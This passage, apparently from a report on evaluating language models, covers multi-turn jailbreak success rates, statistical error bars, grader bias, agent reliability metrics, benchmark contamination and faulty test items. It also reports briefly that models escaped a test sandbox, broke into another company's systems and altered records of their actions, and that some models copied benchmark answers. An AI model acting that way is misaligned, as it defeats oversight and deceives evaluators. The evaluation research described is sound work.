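Switching on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a safety score for the model is almost meaningless without the reasoning setting. The type of tactic mattered less on average. Conley and Chang grouped the conversations into five families of strategy, whose success rates across all models ranged from 20% to 30%. Within each family, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

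Independent work supports the general finding that conversations expose weaknesses that single prompts don't. Among the studies that Conley and Chang cite, one from 2025 by Singhania and colleagues found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. Another from that year tested an automated attacker that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns. Both studies predate most of the 15 models, so they can't confirm the ranking. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, an earlier Cisco study of eight open models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks, but that study isn't independent evidence.

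Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product normally has. Chang told Help Net Security that these layers reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The reduction will vary by product, so a company that wants to know its own exposure has to attack the complete system, with the same settings and filters its customers will use.

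## Scoring: repeated runs, graders and error bars

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, and then 385 after the tester rewords them. The drop from 80% to 77% may come from the rewording, but it may also come from the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, grading mistakes, or the software that ran the test. The tester has to rule out these other causes before calling the model fragile.

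### How far chance can move a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error estimates how far the score on the sample typically lies from the score on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong answers it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction correct and n is the number of questions, so a score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, in this case from 76.5% to 83.5%.

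If the two scores came from different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points. The drop would then be 3.0 points with a margin of 5.1 either way, so it could easily be chance. But the tester asked the same questions twice, and a question that was hard before the rewording is usually hard afterwards. Comparing the results question by question removes this shared difficulty. If *d* is the drop and *f* is the share of questions whose result changed in either direction, the standard error of the paired difference is

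$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{n}}$$

If the model lost 25 correct answers and gained 10, the flip rate *f* is 0.07, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the interval for the drop runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. That drop is probably real. If the model lost 45 and gained 30, the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4, and the same 3-point drop could be chance. A higher flip rate therefore also makes the estimate of the drop less precise.

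The same quantities show how many questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of *d* at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{f - d^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 600 questions if 7% of results change and about 1,300 if 15% do. Miller works a similar example with continuous scores, arrives at 969, and recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. The variance he gives as 1/9 should be 1/12, which lowers his answer to about 730. His advice is still reasonable because right-or-wrong scores are usually noisier than the continuous scores in his example.

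All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. The remedy is to add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them. With s_ic for the score on question *i* of group *c* and s̄ for the average,

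$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(s_{ic} - \bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

In Miller's data, this raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Robustness tests routinely produce groups of related answers, because they include several altered copies of each item. Five paraphrases of each of 500 questions give 2,500 answers, and at 80% accuracy the simple formula, which treats those answers as independent, gives a standard error of 0.8 points. If results for paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is actually about 1.5 points, only slightly better than the 1.8 points from the 500 original questions alone.

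### Randomness in the model's answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Answering every question *K* times and averaging reduces this part of the noise:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{variance within questions}}{K}\Bigr)$$

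If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain. Repeats help most with small benchmarks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from about 13 points to about 7.

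If the answer is a single token and the tester can read the model's token probabilities, the tester can use the probability of the right answer as the score. This removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't work for models that reason in writing before they answer.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, to reduce randomness in the scores, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model always gets right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. This turns the randomness into a difference between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. The score can also shift, and in one of Miller's examples it rises from 67% to 75% with no change in the model.

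### Failures too rare to see

When a test finds no failures, the usual interval has zero width, so it doesn't show how high the true failure rate could be. The reasoning used earlier for samples of paraphrases gives an upper limit. With no failures in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A model that produces no harmful replies in 500 trials could still produce them in about 0.6% of cases, or 6,000 in a million requests.

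If a model fails on average once in a thousand tries, a test of 1,000 tries has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tries.

After release, people often know about failures but not how many requests they came from. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out that incident counts can't be turned into rates unless somebody also records exposure, such as hours of use or the number of tool calls.

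Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test does not show. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query can have a probability of one in 10,000 without ever producing the behaviour in a test. If *n* queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is

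$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, the risk is again about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Usually a few queries are much worse than the rest, so the forecast depends on how bad the worst ones get as their number grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

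$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They then extend the line to shares too small to observe. If p is the probability for the worst query, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about one in 465 and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

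For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, ran them on Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time with their method and 72% of the time with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

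The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one specific sentence, which can be computed without generating replies but is far smaller than the probability of getting any useful harmful answer. In a smaller test that generated many replies to each query, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

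Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model receives in use. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies breaks this assumption, as does any group of users the tester did not foresee. Their results can help a developer decide whether to test further before release, but can't show that a model is safe from attack.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

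An agent that handles refunds has to succeed on every request, while a programmer who can check several suggestions may need only one good one. Two scores capture this difference. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* tries at a task, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If every try succeeds independently with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

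With p = 0.8 and five tries, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. A developer could report either figure, or the single-try success rate of 80%, for the same agent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this kind of variation at Princeton University. For each task *t* they take the share of runs that succeed, p̂ₜ, and define

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

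where *T* is the number of tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. At a success rate of 80% the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. This is also the lowest consistency possible for an agent with 80% accuracy overall. An agent that always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the others has the same accuracy and a consistency of 1. Its pass^5 is 80%, and its owner can find out which tasks to keep away from it.

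The formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Multiplying the shortfall from 1 by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task, removes this bias. On the Princeton team's public results page, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 32.1% accuracy and a consistency of 0.69, and another with 72.3% and 0.58. Those accuracies fit three runs per task for the weaker agent and five for the stronger one. The correction lowers the consistencies to about 0.54 and 0.48, so the weaker agent is still more consistent, largely because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

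### The Princeton agent study

Rabanser and colleagues borrow their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers judge a system on more than its average performance. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study uses the 26 that they verified.

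Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which don't offer that setting. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or rewriting dates, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

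Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the original instructions:

$$\text{prompt robustness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on originals}},\; 1\right)$$

The metrics for faults and changed environments work the same way. Like the drop in accuracy, all three compare averages, so they miss changes that cancel out.

The table lists the twelve metrics with results for two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, taken from the team's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. OpenAI released the models in December 2025 and April 2026.

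| Metric | What it compares or counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure across runs | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Action types | Mix of actions across runs | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Action order | Sequence of actions across runs | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Resources | Cost, time and calls across runs | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with failing tools | 1.000 | 1.000 |
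| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed formats | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with paraphrases | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 1 minus expected calibration error | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier | 1 minus the Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | Share of runs without a rule violation | 0.949 | 0.936 |
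| Harm severity | 1 minus average severity of violations | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| **Accuracy** | | 60.3% | 79.5% |

GPT-5.5's gain in consistency over GPT-5.2 is smaller than it looks. Both models' accuracies are consistent with three runs of 26 tasks, although the published protocol has five runs. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the difference in outcome consistency comes from one task. The difference in compliance comes from one run. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks in every run and another five in only some runs. Its accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

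Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose only a little across all 15 models over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely on GAIA. *Key Findings*, the team's online summary, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model.

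Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks to check. An earlier edition of the results, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gave that model a discrimination of 0.42, worse than guessing. Recent models generally discriminate better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some have become worse. Even on τ-bench, for most models, acting only on the agent's most confident answers was no better than picking answers at random.

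Most agents scored nearly perfectly on handling faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with changes in wording. This may be partly because the faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in a fault that reaches the agent, so an agent making ten calls would meet no such fault about 80% of the time. The paraphrases may also have been harsher than intended. The software removed formatting debris and paraphrases shorter than ten characters, but these checks would not catch a paraphrase that changed the meaning.

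Recent models broke the rules of the airline tasks less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does serious damage the other 1%.

They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that runs the agent and gives it tools. The choice of metrics was partly subjective. Temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings people use. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also needs care because two of the three robustness metrics were already close to their maximum, so the overall score had less room to rise than accuracy did. The evidence is stronger for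 the narrower finding that agents still get different results on the same task and often can't tell which attempts failed.

### Graders and their errors

The safety scores in the Princeton study depend on GPT-4o, which read a record of each run and rated the severity of its errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high" severity, but the researchers counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as "medium", with half the weight of a "high". The agents would have looked worse if the researchers had used the labels they gave the grader.

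A natural first check on a grader is how often it agrees with people, but this percentage can mislead when one label is rare. If 5% of replies are harmful, a grader that calls everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every harmful reply. Its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. Two model graders can also disagree, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus did over which statements in the rewritten GSM-Symbolic questions were irrelevant.

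Model graders tend to be biased and may favour longer answers, the first answer in a comparison, or answers written in a style like their own. Testers can check for position bias by swapping the two answers and grading them again. Graders also need to see the reasoning as well as the final answer to detect some failures. Pan and colleagues, for example, count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning.

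A tester who knows how often the grader errs can correct the overall rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the model have graded. Suppose the grader is looking for harmful replies. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless replies that it passes. If θ is the true rate, the grader flags a share r = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives

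$$\theta = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 12% of 500 replies. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. Even if no reply were harmful, this grader would flag about 5% of them, so it is a poor tool for measuring failures that are rarer than its false positives.

The correction adds uncertainty, because people have graded only a sample. Approximately,

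$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat r) + (1-\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q_0) + \theta^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q_1)}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

If the calibration set contained 200 harmless and 50 harmful replies, the 95% interval for the true rate is about ±4.7 points. Without the correction, the interval would have been ±2.8 points, but centered on the wrong rate. When failures are rare, having people grade more harmless replies narrows the interval most, because the specificity term has much more weight than the sensitivity term.

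A calibration set from one model may not suit another. Suppose models A and B both give harmful replies 8% of the time, but B's way of writing about dangerous subjects leads the grader to flag 15% of its harmless replies, compared with 5% for A. The grader flags 11.8% of A's replies and 21.0% of B's. Correcting B with A's error rates still gives 18.8%, more than twice the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against sharing one calibration set between models by default. It recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals, and stating which sources of randomness each interval covers. In one of its examples, from mathematics, two models were almost tied, so even a modest leftover bias could produce a false claim about which was better.

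The same concern applies to robustness tests that compare one model's scores on original and altered prompts. If the altered prompts change the style of the replies, the grader's errors may change too, and the measured drop in score will include that change. A tester can check for this by having people grade samples of both sets of replies.

### The software and the company serving the model

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how a model's score depends on how the test is run. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

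That spread was not statistically significant. Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated the test with nothing changed, and a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points. The spread therefore reflects the size of the benchmark more than the wording of the prompts. Reassuringly, Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its independent results.

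The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out what a model can do. Tuning the scaffold to each model makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some of the tuning may fit only the test.

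Companies that host the same open model can also deliver very different results. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites a chart of Epoch AI's results in which scores for the model GLM-4.6 ranged from about 80% with some hosts to below 40% with others. Much of this gap arose because some hosts rejected requests when there were too many, returned empty replies, or cut replies off early, rather than because the model answered wrongly. In these host tests, Epoch AI tried each request up to three times and then counted an error as a failed answer, but it normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the model scores it publishes.

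Faults like these can be mistaken for a lack of robustness. If a tester runs the original questions on a quiet day and the distorted ones on a busy day, rejected requests will look like damage from the distortion. Running both versions together, in random order, prevents this. In another case, the service forwarding Epoch AI's requests did not pass one host the correct setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels. A tester could have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference.

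The interface can also affect a model's score. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts offer. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Rabanser and colleagues used the older one for OpenAI's models, which may have lowered those models' scores slightly.

A scaffold can inflate a score too. The Princeton team's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* records that in December 2025 the team withdrew all results from one scaffold because the scaffold's file of solved examples contained test items. The team had to inspect the scaffold to find the problem, since the agents gave the right answers and neither a confidence interval nor a careful grader would have revealed it.

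Pan and colleagues want every reliability claim to apply to one exact configuration, and they want the affected parts retested whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes. For a published score, that means reporting the model version, host, prompt, temperature, scaffold, grader and number of runs, and keeping the raw replies so that others can regrade them.

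## Keeping a benchmark unseen, correct and hard enough

A benchmark can become misleading over time, even if it is scored carefully. Test items leak into training data, so a model may recall answers it could not have worked out. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key make up a growing share of the recorded errors. Eventually most models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, which is known as saturation.

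### Searching for leaked items

The standard search for contamination looks for shared runs of words. The tester cuts each test item into every run of *n* consecutive tokens, known as n-grams, and looks for them in the training data. If G(x) is the set of n-grams in item *x* and G(D) the set in the data,

$$x \text{ is contaminated if } G(x) \cap G(D) \neq \varnothing$$

*Agent2World* (2025) applies this rule, with runs of 10 tokens, to 50 programming tasks on which an agent could search the web. No reference solution shared such a run with the pages the agent retrieved.

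A search for matching ten-word runs misses paraphrased questions. A 50-word question contains 41 such runs, and replacing every tenth word changes all of them while leaving the question easy to recognise. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which rephrased test items passed filters of this kind. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on those items matched GPT-4 on the test.

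Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks with a search engine and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found between 1% and 47% of the items, depending on the benchmark. Models generally did significantly better on the leaked items of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but leaks made little difference on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Searches like this therefore can't prove whether a score is inflated, even when they find a match.

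Angulo and colleagues sort leaks by what would have stopped them.

| Type | What the model gets | What prevents or exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Controlling the sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks it to predict | Asking about matters still open when training ended |
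| Distributional | Many items of the same pattern | Changing names and numbers and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the test and reading the record of each run |

A private test set prevents only direct leaks. For example, if a hospital writes secret questions from published case reports, a model trained on those reports may still have memorized the answers.

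The categories are hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders applied the scheme to 29 documents, their agreement on each question, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. The table is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to compare how well developers guard against leaks.

### Writing a new test to the same recipe

A tester can write new benchmark items of the same kind and see whether scores fall, instead of looking for leaked ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does better on GSM8K has probably benefited from exposure to it.

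Most of the work went into making the sets equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Because the new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, the team dropped another 170 problems to match it. This guards against the problem with larger numbers that later affected GSM-Symbolic.

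People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, 19 annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In a timed test, 14 other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty, but there is no sign that GSM1k is harder.

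The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all Microsoft Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama-2 model more than 25 times its size.

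To test whether memorisation explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems. With *c* characters in a problem and *x*ᵢ for its tokens, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A model trained on a text tends to assign it a higher probability. The rank correlation between this probability and the gap was 0.36, so memorisation probably contributed to the gap but doesn't explain most of the variation. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability, and their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but they had almost no gap. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by collecting similar problems for training or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

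It is less clear why the strongest models showed no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at school mathematics that having seen the answers no longer matters. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The GSM-Symbolic results fit this pattern.

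GSM1k's makers promised to publish the benchmark once leading open models scored above 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Before that, they had to send the problems to every company whose closed models they tested. In case those copies leaked, they held back a few more problems that no model had received.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can browse the web may find a benchmark's answers online without having memorised them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could log in full. They flagged search results from sites that host datasets or exam questions and measured how much of each question appeared word for word on the pages the agent opened. A language model then judged whether a page also gave the answer. On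 a benchmark labelled by hand, this judge had no false positives but missed one leak in six.

On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent came across the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions. In the largest group of these, 324 questions, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% on questions where a suspicious site appeared in the search results but the agent found neither the question nor the answer on a page. If the two groups are equally difficult, scoring 84.4% on the 324 questions would have lowered its overall score of 87.3% by about 2 points. The same agent scored 72.5% without web search, so most of the benefit of searching came from something other than copied answers.

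Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, on questions from the difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious site appeared. But the agent found the answer online for only 3 of the 149 questions, so copying can account for at most 2 points. The rest may reflect differences between the questions in the two groups. Leaks are much more common on some older tests. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from the benchmark MedQA.

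Cutting off internet access keeps a model from looking up answers online, but the test environment can also contain answers. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the software project's version history may include the fix that a person later wrote. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test with no network access and with all history after the bug report deleted.

Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and an independent investigation found that the models had altered some records of their actions. Benchmark makers therefore can't certify in advance that nobody will look up the answers. Whoever runs the test has to check each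 run without relying only on the model's own transcript.

### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. An agent solves a task if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and a second team checked any fault they reported.

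They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The auditors looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. That is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also be faulty. An agent that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

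Faulty tests also favor contaminated models, since a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. These cases show that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised each model's score.

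OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but the replacement had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Benchmarks outside coding also have faults, as τ-bench's airline tasks show.

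### Why errors matter more near the top

Suppose a share *q* of the items is faulty, so that even a perfect answer counts as wrong, and a model fails a share *e* of the sound items. Then

$$\text{measured error} = q + (1-q)\,e$$

With q = 5%, a model that fails 40% of the sound items has a measured error of 43%, and about an eighth of that comes from the faulty items. A model that fails 2% of the sound items has a measured error of 6.9%, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the faulty items. If a developer then halves the real failures to 1%, the measured error falls only to 5.95%, so an important improvement looks negligible on the leaderboard.

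Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 popular benchmarks to see how many of the models' remaining errors were real. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed GSM8K problem, for example, gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

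The table gives results for three of them. SVAMP consists of simple arithmetic problems, and Winograd tests whether a model can tell which of two things a pronoun refers to. The errors are averages over 24 models.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
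| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

(Elsewhere the same paper puts the share of faulty GSM8K questions at 5%, but 26 of 300 is 8.7%.)

On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors. The remaining errors were real, and some formed patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event over 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added one to the result of a division with no remainder, and did so in 20% of problems where the answer was a prime number. These models are now old, but nobody could have seen such patterns among the errors caused by faulty questions.

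Faults in GSM8K also affect how its scores compare with those on GSM1k. The average model missed 3.4% of GSM8K questions before cleaning and 1.9% afterwards, so faults had lowered scores by about 1.5 points. GSM1k should have fewer faults because other people had to reach the same answer to each question independently. A model with no memory of GSM8K should therefore score slightly higher on GSM1k, as some Claude models did. A model that scores equally on both may still have gained a little from memorising GSM8K.

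This way of cleaning misses a faulty question if every model gives the official answer, which is more likely if the models have memorised that answer. The models gave the official answer to most of the 26 GSM8K questions that the team removed. Either those questions had an obvious reading despite their faults, or some models remembered the answers. Checking a random sample of the questions that every model got "right" would show roughly how many faults remain.

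### Replacing a saturated test

Vendrow and colleagues object to retiring a benchmark when scores reach 90–95%, because developers then never have to fix the last failures. A saturated test may be useless for ranking the best models but still show whether a model can be trusted with simple work. To show this, the test needs to be clean and large. By the rule given earlier for tests with no observed failures, a perfect score on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions is still compatible with a failure rate of 1.1%.

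Testers need new items to rank models once scores on a benchmark level off. LAION-C was made after this happened with ImageNet-C. Developers can't train directly on a private test set, so it stays unseen for longer than a public one, but scores on it can level off just as quickly, and outsiders can't check it for faults. Because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public, OpenAI's auditors could examine them and others can dispute the findings.

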